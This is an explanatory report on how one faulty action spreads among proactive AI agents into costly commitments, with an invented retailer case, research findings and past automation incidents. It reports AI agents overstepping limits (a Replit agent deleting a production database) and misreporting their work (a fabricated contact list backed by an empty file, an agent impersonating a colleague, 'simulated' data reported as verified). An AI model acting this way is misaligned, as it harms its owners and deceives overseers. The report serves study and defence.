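# Cascading actions among proactive AI agents: how one faulty action leads to commitments before people can intervene, and how to contain it

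## Proactive agents, authority limits and commitments

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to pursue a goal over several steps, acting through other software and adjusting to the results. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers, process documents and arrange travel. Most agents wait for a request, but some start work unprompted, such as when an email arrives or a stock figure changes. If an organisation runs several of these, one agent's action can trigger another. An early mistake can then lead to orders, payments, deletions or bookings, even when each agent is working as its owner intended. Agents can complete the whole chain in minutes, before the people responsible for them have looked at any of it.

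### What sets an agent in motion

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model that repeatedly plans how to make progress, acts with the tools available and observes the outcome. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else. The harness builds the model's context (the text it receives at each step) and carries out or refuses its tool calls (requests to run a search or place an order, for example). A purchase order reaches a supplier only if the harness sends it, so a spending limit in the harness's code holds whatever the model writes, while a limit in the model's instructions holds only as long as the model follows them.

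In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) illustrated the difference between reactive and proactive agents with an email suggesting a meeting. A reactive agent waits for its user to ask it to schedule the meeting, while a proactive agent notices the email and offers to schedule it. They wrote the proactive agent as a function, P = f(E, A, S), where E is the latest event, A is the user's recent activity, S is the state of the environment, such as the open files and web pages, and P is the task the agent proposes, which may be no task at all. In their design, the user still had to accept P before the agent did anything. The best of the small models they trained reached an F1 score (a single figure that counts both unwanted offers and missed ones) of 66.47%, so the user had many mistakes to catch. A user can dismiss an unwanted offer in a moment, but the same misjudgement can do much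 more harm if the agent goes ahead without asking.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intervention depth" for how far an agent goes before a person has a say. At the three levels it distinguishes, an agent can prepare, gathering material without presenting it or changing anything; suggest, presenting its work for review; or execute, acting without further confirmation. Users seem to care about intervention depth separately from whether the work is right. In a study with 30 participants, trust fell sharply after a single case where the agent's depth did not match what the participant wanted, even though the outcome was correct.

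Here, a proactive agent is an AI agent that starts actions when a trigger occurs, without a request from a person. Oh and colleagues treat the activation trigger, which prompts the agent to look for work, as a separate choice. It can be a request the user has already made, an outside event, or a review the agent runs on its own. The risky combination is an outside event as the trigger and an agent that carries out the action itself, because then no person requests the action or approves it.

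Companies have reason to allow that combination, because an agent that asks about every routine order saves little work. The usual compromise is an authority limit, a bound on what one agent may do without approval, such as $50,000 per order. In Oh and colleagues' terms, the depth changes at this limit, from executing orders below $50,000 to suggesting orders above it and waiting for approval.

Authority limits are meant to control commitments, which are actions with effects outside the agent system that its owner cannot freely take back. An order is a commitment once the supplier has accepted it, but not while it is still a draft. Deleting a customer's only copy of a file is also a commitment. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry stored information from one task to the next, draws a similar line between an agent's internal records and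 its external commitments. It argues that each commitment must remain traceable to the stored record that authorised it. These records can be old, and they include the conditions under which an agent acts unprompted, saved login credentials that outlast the user's intention, and procedures that worked once but no longer fit the situation. The only human judgement behind a purchase today may therefore be a decision someone made several months ago.

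### How one agent's output becomes another's trigger

Reid and colleagues use the word "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a direct software call, a message in ordinary language, or a file system that both agents read and write. A link between reactive agents mostly carries information, but a link to a proactive agent can also prompt it to start acting. Lu and colleagues' function works the same way whether the event E is an email from John or an entry that another agent has just made in the order book.

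After consulting a selection of companies in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues concluded that few organisations deliberately connect their agents. The main exception was coding tools in which one agent hands parts of a job to others. They had not yet seen a company deliberately connect agents across several business functions, though they expected the efficiency gains to make this attractive. They also found that agents working for different people in one organisation may interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Similarly, if a purchasing agent writes to the order system and a freight agent watches that system, the two are linked even if nobody planned the connection.

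### An invented example: a retailer with five agents

The following case and its figures are invented. The business is more connected than most that Reid and colleagues describe, but each step in the case is ordinary.

A retailer runs five proactive agents. At minute 0, the forecasting agent reads a sales file and mistakes units for cases of 12, so 500 units become 6,000 and its forecast overstates demand twelvefold. The new forecast triggers the purchasing agent, which places six orders between minutes 2 and 7. The treasury agent draws on the company's credit line to pay the deposits the orders require. The freight agent then books transport, one booking for every two orders, and finally the marketing agent buys a promotion to help sell the stock. A person stops all the agents at minute 45.

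| Minute | Agent | Authority limit | Action | Committed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forecasting | – | Overstates demand twelvefold | $0 |
| 2 to 7 | Purchasing | $50,000 per order | Places six orders of $40,000 | $240,000 |
| 8 | Treasury | $100,000 a day | Draws $90,000 of credit for deposits | $240,000 |
| 10 to 12 | Freight | $20,000 per booking | Makes three bookings of $18,000 | $294,000 |
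| 15 | Marketing | $15,000 | Buys a $12,000 promotion | $306,000 |

The $306,000 total excludes the $90,000 of credit because the credit pays for part of the orders already counted. No agent exceeded its limit. The purchasing agent committed almost five times its maximum for one order, but that limit applies to each order separately. The treasury agent's limit is a daily total, but it covers only what that agent draws. The retailer had set no limit on what the five agents could commit in total.

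The misreading at minute 0 is the seed fault, the first faulty action or belief, from which the others follow. (A "belief" here is a false statement recorded as true by an agent, and the term does not imply that the agent has a mind.) The sequence is a cascade, in which a seed fault leads other agents to act wrongly although each stays within its authority limit. The 45 minutes are the oversight latency, the time from the seed fault until a person's intervention takes effect on every agent in the chain, including the time needed to notice a problem. The last commitment came at minute 15, so the intervention half an hour later prevented none of them. A stop at minute 9 would have saved the retailer $66,000, but the six orders would have remained in force.

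### Accidents, false beliefs and attacks

A single agent can do serious damage without a cascade. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, recounts how an agent on the coding platform Replit invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database with one command. Tighter permissions on that agent would have been a sensible remedy. The retailer's case is different because the forecaster, the agent at fault, spent nothing, and the agents that spent the money handled their input as intended. Reid and colleagues draw much the same distinction between an isolated error and what they call a cascading reliability failure, in which another agent accepts an erroneous output as valid input and the consequences often broaden at each step. Their category is somewhat wider because it includes chains that end only in a wrong answer.

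An error can also spread between agents without leading to a commitment. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look it up, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a plausible name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The episode wasted more than eight hours of each agent's time. By this account, however, no one bought, sent or deleted anything because of the list, so there was nothing to undo once the agents stopped searching. If one of them had been a proactive agent and had paid for a mailing to the 93 people, the same false belief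 would have been the seed fault of a cascade.

The distinction between a faulty action and an attack is less clear. OWASP (2025), the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit best known for ranking software security risks, lists cascading failures as a separate entry, ASI08, in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, defines the entry as covering "a single fault or malicious event" that spreads across linked agents and does more harm as each acts in turn. In his example from cyber defence, a detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack. Other agents treat the alert as authoritative and follow their automated playbooks, shutting down services and isolating parts of the network, so the organisation causes its own outage. The false alert may be the model's own error or an intruder may have planted it,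 but the later steps are the same.

The cause still matters for prevention. Most of the neighbouring entries, as summarised in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), concern deliberate interference, such as hidden instructions that redirect an agent, poisoned memory and forged messages between agents. Checking a message's sender and integrity is a reasonable defence against forgery, but it would not have helped the retailer, whose forecast came unaltered from the right agent through the right channel. An attacker can also choose the most damaging seed fault and try again after a failure, though accidents can happen even in a system that is perfectly secure against outsiders. Sotiropoulos and colleagues attach a named incident to six of the ten entries, but not to cascading failures, so the entry's inclusion is little evidence of how often cascades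 occur.

### Who governs the agents

The retailer owns all five agents and can, in principle, stop any of them. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, the first of three settings that they distinguish by the minimum set of rules binding any two interacting agents. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment, such as a trading platform, and accept common rules, but each governs only its own agents. In an open environment, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, and any governance comes from standards that participants adopt voluntarily.

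Suppose the freight agent belonged to a haulage company on a shared logistics platform. The retailer could ask to cancel the three bookings on the platform's terms, but it could not stop the haulier's agent or see what that agent had gone on to reserve. With a haulier found on the open internet, there might be no agreed cancellation terms. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation can misjudge which setting it is in. A company that governs all its own agents may assume that a person handles its orders at the supplier. If the supplier uses an agent instead, the chain of actions is already beyond the company's control, and each of the retailer's six orders could trigger agents that the retailer does not know about.

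### The vocabulary of safeguards

The retailer had no shared action budget, a single limit on the combined actions of several agents. An organisation can set this limit in money, number of actions or irreversible effects. One way to enforce it is with a ledger, a single record that checks the group's running total before each action takes effect. The freight agent's first booking would then count against the same budget as the six orders before it. Alternatively, the organisation can divide the budget in advance and give each agent an escrow quota, a fixed share that the agent can check without consulting the ledger every time.

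Budgets limit how much an agent can commit, while a hold gives people time to intervene. A hold is a set delay before an agent's decision takes effect, during which anyone with the authority can cancel the action without penalty. If every order had been held for an hour, the person who intervened at minute 45 could have cancelled all six before any supplier received them.

There are two remedies for actions already taken, rollback and compensation. In a rollback, an operator restores an agent or system to a checkpoint, which is a saved earlier state. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works for their survey and found that the research concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving stored state than on governing or recovering it. Even if the retailer returned its forecasting agent to a checkpoint from before minute 0 and had a correct forecast again, its suppliers would still be preparing $240,000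 of goods. Those orders call for compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one that can't be erased, such as a cancellation that the supplier agrees to for a fee, or a refund of the deposit.

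## How a fault spreads between agents that each stay within their limits

The retailer would have had nothing to cancel if one of the four later agents had questioned the forecast. Researchers have studied why agents seldom question each other's output, mostly in teams of agents that answer questions or write code on request. The studies show how a false statement gets from one agent to the next and how often a later agent removes it. They don't show how much money a cascade would commit, because those teams don't buy anything.

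### From a misreading to a purchase order

A proactive agent's decision to act at all can be the fault that starts a cascade. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on an emulated Android phone with 64 tasks that came without any instruction. The agent received the time, the place, the state of the phone and a log of the user's past actions, and it had to act, ask permission or do nothing. For example, ordering coffee when the user arrives at the office in the morning may be right only if that is the user's routine. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 84.4% of the easy tasks and 53.1% of the hard ones, failing 20 in total. Chen and colleagues sorted these failures by hand and found that the agent had intervened without good reason in 60% of them and wrongly stayed passive in 20%.

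Twelve unwarranted actions are a small sample, and each phone had a single agent, so the benchmark covers the initial faulty action but not its spread between agents. Later agents would find such an action hard to catch, because an unwanted order can be complete, correctly addressed and within the limit. Making agents more cautious also makes them miss actions they should take. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba, stayed silent in 73.7% of the cases that called for silence, but it acted in only 31.8% of those that called for action, compared with 70.8% for Sonnet 4.6.

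The retailer's seed fault was a misreading, and it became dangerous when the forecasting agent stated it as a fact. A forecast of "6,000 units" doesn't show which sales file it came from, or that the agent had to choose between units and cases. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) describes a similar error between two agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had to agree on a route across a small street map. Only one agent could see the walls, and it swapped rows and columns when it listed them. Its partner corrected some coordinates and checked the agreed route step by step, but it never challenged the list of walls, so the invented walls shaped that route.

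The handoff can itself introduce errors. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that is accurate but omits the departure city and travel class. Because most of the company's travellers are executives at head office, the booking agent fills in the details that would suit them and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

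The receiving agent then builds on what it has received. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion would fail were the claim removed from its context. The retailer's purchase orders meet the second condition even if they never mention demand, because without the forecast there would be no reason for them. A proactive agent also treats the claim as permission to act. Reid and colleagues observe that agents tend to assume a request from another agent is authorised, and a forecast has the same effect as a request on an agent with a standing instruction to keep stock in line with it.

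Once the purchasing agent acts on the false claim, there are six real orders that suppliers have accepted. The freight agent reads those orders and the marketing agent reads the incoming stock, but neither record shows the confusion over cases. If the forecasting agent later treated a full order book as a sign of demand, it would take the result of its own mistake as evidence that its forecast was right.

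Even a single agent can mistake its own action for evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It treated the message in the chat as proof that it had asked Alex.

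### Why every check passes

The retailer could check the purchasing agent in two ways, but neither would catch the fault. Every order passes a check against the $50,000 limit, and separate checks of this kind provably cannot protect a joint limit. The agent would also pass a check of whether it did its job properly, because its orders were the right size for a forecast of 6,000 units.

The same holds for treasury, freight and marketing. Each agent's work is correct if its input is correct, so four successful checks show only that the outcome is right if the forecast is right. A fifth agent with the same kind of check would not catch an error in the forecast. To catch it, an agent or person has to compare the forecast with information from outside the chain, such as the original sales file or last month's orders. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)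 reports a case in which a sequence of agents had to estimate a probability, and the later agents settled on a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had supplied any substantial evidence.

### Conditions that make spread likelier

Reid and colleagues list several system properties that raise the risk of a fault spreading but aren't failures themselves. One is the use of free-text handoffs, because a sentence can leave out a detail and still look complete. They recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in a fixed set of fields. In the travel example, an empty field for the departure airport would stop the booking until the chatbot had asked the contractor. Structured handoffs would help the retailer less, because the forecasting agent had misread the unit. The quantity field would accept 6,000, and the unit field would repeat the mistake. A rule that rejects any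 forecast several times higher than the previous one would have caught the error.

A shared base model also increases the risk, because agents built on the same model tend to have the same blind spots and are therefore less likely to catch each other's errors. If three reviewing agents each miss 10% of errors, all three will miss the same error one time in a thousand when their misses are independent, but one time in ten when their misses coincide completely. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using models from different companies should therefore help somewhat, although the AI Village agents that searched for an invented contact list already ran on a mixture of models.

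Reid and colleagues describe systems in which each agent verifies its own piece and none compares the final result with what the user wanted. This gap may matter most for proactive agents, because a cascade that begins with, say, a change in a sales file has no user request to check against. The nearest substitute is the purpose of the whole system, such as holding enough stock for expected sales, which the retailer would have to write down in a form that a checker can test.

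The standard catalogue of such failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sort failures into 14 types under three headings: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification of the task. They derived these categories from a close reading of 150 records of agents at work, and collected more than 1,600 annotated records from seven software frameworks. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST comes from systems whose agents share a coordinator and a workspace, and identifies further failures that arise only when agents serve different people or hold private information. The retailer's agents have one owner but no coordinator, so they fall somewhere between the two settings, and MAST fits them only in part.

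### Evidence from 95 failed runs

A MAST label describes how a failure looked at the end. Wang and colleagues, at Villanova University, studied where the fault had entered and whether anything along the way could have exposed it. They took failed runs from two public collections, most of them attempts by agent teams to answer research questions using the web, files and code. Instances of Anthropic's Claude read each run in full and recorded where the fault began, how it spread, any evidence against it and any response. This produced usable records for 95 failures.

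Faults entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run (across the 88 runs from the larger collection). In 42% of the 95 cases, the fault began when an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In 26%, it began when an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it never ran. Misread or dropped observations, like the retailer's, accounted for 11%, but they tended to spread for more steps before they showed (a median of 8.5, compared with 5 for made-up information). Usually, as with the retailer's forecast, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and the belief was then acted on.

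In 68 of the runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs (31%). The flag came from the agent that had made the mistake or from its coordinator in 17 of these runs, and from a tool or verifier in 9. Another agent raised it in only 3, which is discouraging for a company that relies on its agents to catch each other's mistakes. None of the responses fully removed the error. A typical response changed the next action but left the false belief in place, so the same problem returned in another form.

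These figures look worse than agents' ordinary performance because of how Wang and colleagues chose their sample. They studied only failed runs, and they defined the main fault in each as the earliest one whose consequences reached the final failure. Faults that an agent noticed and fully repaired would rarely appear in such a sample, so the absence of full repairs does not show how often agents repair errors in general. The annotating model had also read each run to the end, and contradicting evidence is easier to spot once the outcome is known.

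Wang and colleagues had no separate set of human annotations to compare with the model's, but 88 runs already had a human label for the decisive mistake. In 59% of those runs, the model placed the origin within one step of the labelled mistake. The tasks ran in sandboxes (closed test environments) and no run affected an outside system, so the study follows false beliefs up to the point of action but includes no commitments.

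One finding came from a text search of the larger collection and did not depend on the annotating model. In 25 of 58 runs by one agent team, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A proactive agent triggered by that answer would have started work even though the answer came from a crashed run.

Wang and colleagues also had the annotating model assess which safeguards could have reached each fault. By its assessment, an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents left unused could have done so in 74% of runs, the highest share of any safeguard, while restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95. Nobody reran the tasks with these safeguards in place, so the figures are informed guesses.

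### Planting a fault on purpose

Experimenters can avoid the bias towards failures by introducing an error themselves and measuring what happens. Huang, Zhou and colleagues did this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025. They made agents faulty either by rewriting an agent's role so that it made mistakes or by inserting errors directly into its messages. Across six systems and four kinds of task, performance fell by 23.7% when the agents formed a chain, 10.5% in a flat group of peers, and 5.5% in a hierarchy with one agent over two others that could talk to each other.

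Huang and colleagues then added two safeguards. A "challenger" ability let each agent dispute what others sent it, and a separate "inspector" agent reviewed and corrected messages. In the best case, these recovered 96.4% of the loss. The models predate the conference and are now old, and newer ones might be better at noticing a planted error. A second check is likely to remain useful even if the exact percentages change.

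Xie and colleagues modelled the spread mathematically, much as epidemiologists model an infection. For each agent i they track s_i(t), the probability that it has adopted a particular false claim by round t:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − ∏_j (1 − β · a_ij · s_j(t))]

Here a_ij is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 otherwise, β is the chance that one exposure leads to adoption, and δ is the chance per round that an agent drops the claim. The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it from at least one agent they read. Adoption is therefore more likely when several sources repeat the same error.

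While few agents have the claim, the equation simplifies, and the claim spreads if β · ρ(A) > δ. The spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly the connections in A feed messages back among the agents. It is 4 for five agents that all read each other and 2 for a hub that exchanges messages with four workers. For the first arrangement, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025, so β · ρ(A) is 1.48, far above δ.

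The criterion doesn't capture how a fault spreads along a one-way chain, which matters for the retailer. Nothing flows back in such a chain, so ρ(A) is zero and the formula predicts no growth, however readily agents accept errors. But a fault can still pass down the chain and reach every agent once. Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.92 for a chain. If each handoff happens only once, a claim has a 0.92³, or about 78%, chance of surviving three handoffs. That figure may be too high, because they estimated β by counting how often agents repeated a random codeword, and copying a codeword is easier than acting on a false forecast.

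Their main experiment used a more realistic error, an outdated but plausible notice about moving a data source. They put it into the instructions of the first agent in six popular frameworks, each with three or four agents. In five frameworks, every agent adopted the error, including agents whose role was to review the work. In the sixth, a one-way chain, an average of 89.2% of agents did. In the two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error planted in the coordinator reached every agent, while one planted in an ordinary worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

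This also qualifies the good result for hierarchies in Huang and colleagues' study. A hierarchy may contain a subordinate's mistake well but still spread its coordinator's mistake to every other agent. The retailer's forecasting agent looks minor because it has no authority to spend, but every later action depends on its output.

Xie and colleagues placed the seed among the agent's own instructions, which models learn to follow, so their totals are probably inflated. When they instead inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final result in very few runs in most settings. When they presented the claim as company policy, the share of runs rose to between 85% and 100% in most settings for five of the six frameworks. Whether an error spreads seems to depend more on its apparent authority than on its mere presence. In a business, a figure from the agent responsible for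 forecasts has that authority by default.

They also tested a protective layer that splits each message into single claims, compares them with claims already confirmed, and blocks those that fail. Its three modes kept the planted claim out of the final result in 89% to 94% of runs on average. When they removed the blocking but kept the detection, the figure dropped to 3.1%, barely above the 2.2% with no protection. Agents in the Villanova runs also noticed problems, but the error remained.

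### How often a later agent repairs an error

Studies of planted errors or failed runs don't show how often agents ordinarily repair errors. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) comes closer to measuring this. In each run, a planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answered it after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight combinations of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared each agent's answer with the correct one.

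Reid and colleagues conclude from this study that later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. But Barrak's repair rates, between 1% and 10%, appear to be shares of all questions, including the many where there was nothing to repair. The error rates at the start and end of the pipeline suggest that later agents corrected a larger share of the errors. The table shows these rates for the two combinations in which GPT-4o was the planner.

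| Test | Planner wrong (GPT-4o) | Final answer wrong, GPT-4o in all roles | Final answer wrong, Claude as executor and Gemini as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval (school and university exams) | 40.5% | 22.8% | 9.1% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 28.6% | 28.6% | 19.4% |
| PythonIO (programming) | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.8% |

On the exam questions, later agents corrected well over half of the planner's errors across the two combinations. On the other two tests, the pipeline that used GPT-4o throughout ended with the same error rate as its planner, so two rounds of review did not reduce errors overall. Other models did better in the later roles. This fits the concern about shared base models, but Gemini was also by far the strongest of the three models when working alone, so the data can't show whether review improved because the reviewer was a different model or because it was a better one.

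Barrak also compared a plain pipeline with one that had defined roles and validated, structured handoffs. The added structure raised accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on the programming test but made almost no difference for several combinations on the logic test. It also made the pipeline slower and more expensive than a single model.

Each of the later agents in Barrak's study could read the original question and work out the answer again. The retailer's purchasing agent couldn't do the same because it received the forecast but not the sales file. Judging by the study, later agents can repair many errors if they have the means to check, but agents in a business chain often lack those means because each is given only what its own job requires.

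### Whether better models remove the problem

Better models should make seed faults rarer, which would help a lot. In Barrak's study, GPT-4o's plans for the exam questions were wrong 40.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 7.4%, and laboratories have released far stronger models since. Wang and colleagues use a simple model of a long run in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an existing error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. With no repairs, about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without irreversible failure. A 25% chance of repair at each step raises this to about 60%. In the same model, cutting the rate of new errors tenfold, with no repairs, would raise the 10% to about 79%.

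A stronger model may also be better at noticing errors in what other agents send it. A capable purchasing agent might notice that demand had apparently grown twelvefold overnight and ask why. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST categories to newer models and found faulty verification in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 94% and 50% for the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

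One reason not to rely on better models is that being good at a task evidently does not make a model good at judging whether anyone wants it done. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the small Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 65.6% of the hard proactive tasks, compared with 53.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.5% for the larger Qwen3.5-122B. Yet the larger Qwen model was better at carrying out users' vague requests, and Sonnet 4.6 was the best model overall. Training aimed at judging when to act might close the gap, but general progress has not reliably done so.

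Cemri and colleagues argue more broadly that better base models will not be enough to prevent failures, because many come from how people assemble the agents. Their evidence dates from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3, so it doesn't show how current models behave. The argument is strongest where the receiving agent lacks information. An agent that sees only a plausible forecast, with no history to compare it to, has no basis for rejecting it, however capable its model is. If the retailer's forecast had been wrong by 30% instead of twelvefold, even a person in the purchasing agent's place would probably have placed the orders.

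People may also check agents less and let them do more as the agents become more reliable. A company whose forecasting agent errs once a year has less reason to review each forecast than one whose agent errs every week, and more reason to raise the $50,000 limit or connect another agent to the output. Seed faults would become rarer, but each could lead to larger purchases before anyone noticed the error.

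## What recorded incidents show

The experiments on spread ended before any agent had spent money or deleted anything that mattered, so evidence about those later steps has to come from real incidents. The most detailed accounts are of conventional automation, meaning programs that follow fixed rules and contain no language model. Like proactive agents, these programs respond to each other's output without asking a person, but they can't reinterpret a task or look for another way to complete it.

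| Incident | First fault | What ended it | Recorded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | One server missed in a software update | Staff, after about 45 minutes | More than $460 million |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | Disputed | An automatic pause, about 13 minutes after a large sale began | No agreed total |
| AWS, October 2025 | Old network addresses replaced newer ones | Engineers, after 2 hours 37 minutes for the first fault and 14.5 hours for most of its effects | AWS gave no figure |
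| AI Village, mid-2025 | An invented contact list | The agents gave up after four days | The agents' time |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A deletion nobody had requested | Nothing, as it took nine seconds | Three months of data, later recovered |
| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | Disputed | The longest outage lasted six hours | Amazon gave no figure |

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, reconstructed the firm's failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

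In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought so that it could stop once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. On August 1 customers' orders arrived with the flag set. Seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders after the parent orders had been filled.

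The router produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 parent orders in about 45 minutes. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. Similarly, in most of the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, evidence against the error existed but no agent acted on it.

Knight's staff had evidence too. Between 8:01 that morning and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit had no effect on trading because it was not connected to the router. The monitoring screen did not display limits and lagged when trading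 was heavy.

The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, made quickly and with incomplete information, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then started running Power Peg too, which spread the fault from one server to all eight.

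Stopping the router did not cancel the trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or roughly $10 million per minute of trading, and agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013). Other investors also gained or lost money. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them.

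This was one program repeating a mistake more than a cascade, since the other servers malfunctioned only because of the failed repair. But most of the SEC's criticisms would apply equally to a group of agents. Knight had no firm-wide limit that could block orders automatically, which a shared action budget provides, and it did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight had also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without considering whether others could send erroneous orders.

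### The flash crash

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 involved many firms' programs, and it is harder to say that any of them malfunctioned. US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as fast. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a joint report on the crash that September.

By their account, an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. in a market that was already falling. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The firm had set its selling program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and then traded them back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000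 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the selling program sell more. It finished in about 20 minutes, though a sale of the same size earlier that year had taken more than five hours.

Here the programs triggered one another in a loop, though each followed its own rules. At 2:45:28, without anyone having to diagnose the problem, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause led to the rally by giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' timeline also puts the turning point at the pause.

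The pause covered only the futures market. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes as trading firms withdrew. Some sold for a penny because the only offers left were placeholder prices no one expected to trade at. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their level just before the plunge. They did not cancel smaller deviations, such as a sale at 50% below that level.

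People disagree about how much the big sale mattered. The finance blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) quoted a CME statement defending the order as legitimate and putting it at 1.3% of the day's volume in the contract. On that view, there was no seed fault in the ordinary sense, because the program did what its owner wanted, though with a clumsy setting. A company reviewing a cascade among its agents could likewise find a large loss but no single agent to repair.

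### The AWS outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and software to other companies. Late on October 19, 2025, its database service DynamoDB became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to two copies of the same program interfering with each other.

The program maintains DNS records, a directory of network addresses. A planner regularly writes a new list of addresses for each service, and three independent "enactors" apply the latest list. Before starting, an enactor checks once that its list is newer than the one in use. That night, one enactor ran unusually slowly. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main record, its check was out of date, and it replaced a newer list with an old one. A second enactor, which had just finished applying the newest list, then deleted old lists, including the one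 the first had put into use. This emptied the record and left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every enactor from repairing it.

Both enactors followed their rules. The weakness was the delay between the check and the action. A purchasing agent that looks up the remaining budget a few minutes before it orders would have the same weakness.

Engineers identified the source within 50 minutes and restored the records after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but about four fifths of the outage was still to come. A system that manages the physical machines behind EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers, had lost contact with many of those machines. When the database came back, the system tried to reconnect to all of them, but the attempts took so long that they expired and went back in the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers began limiting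 new work and restarting parts of the system, and by 5:28 a.m. customers could start new virtual computers again.

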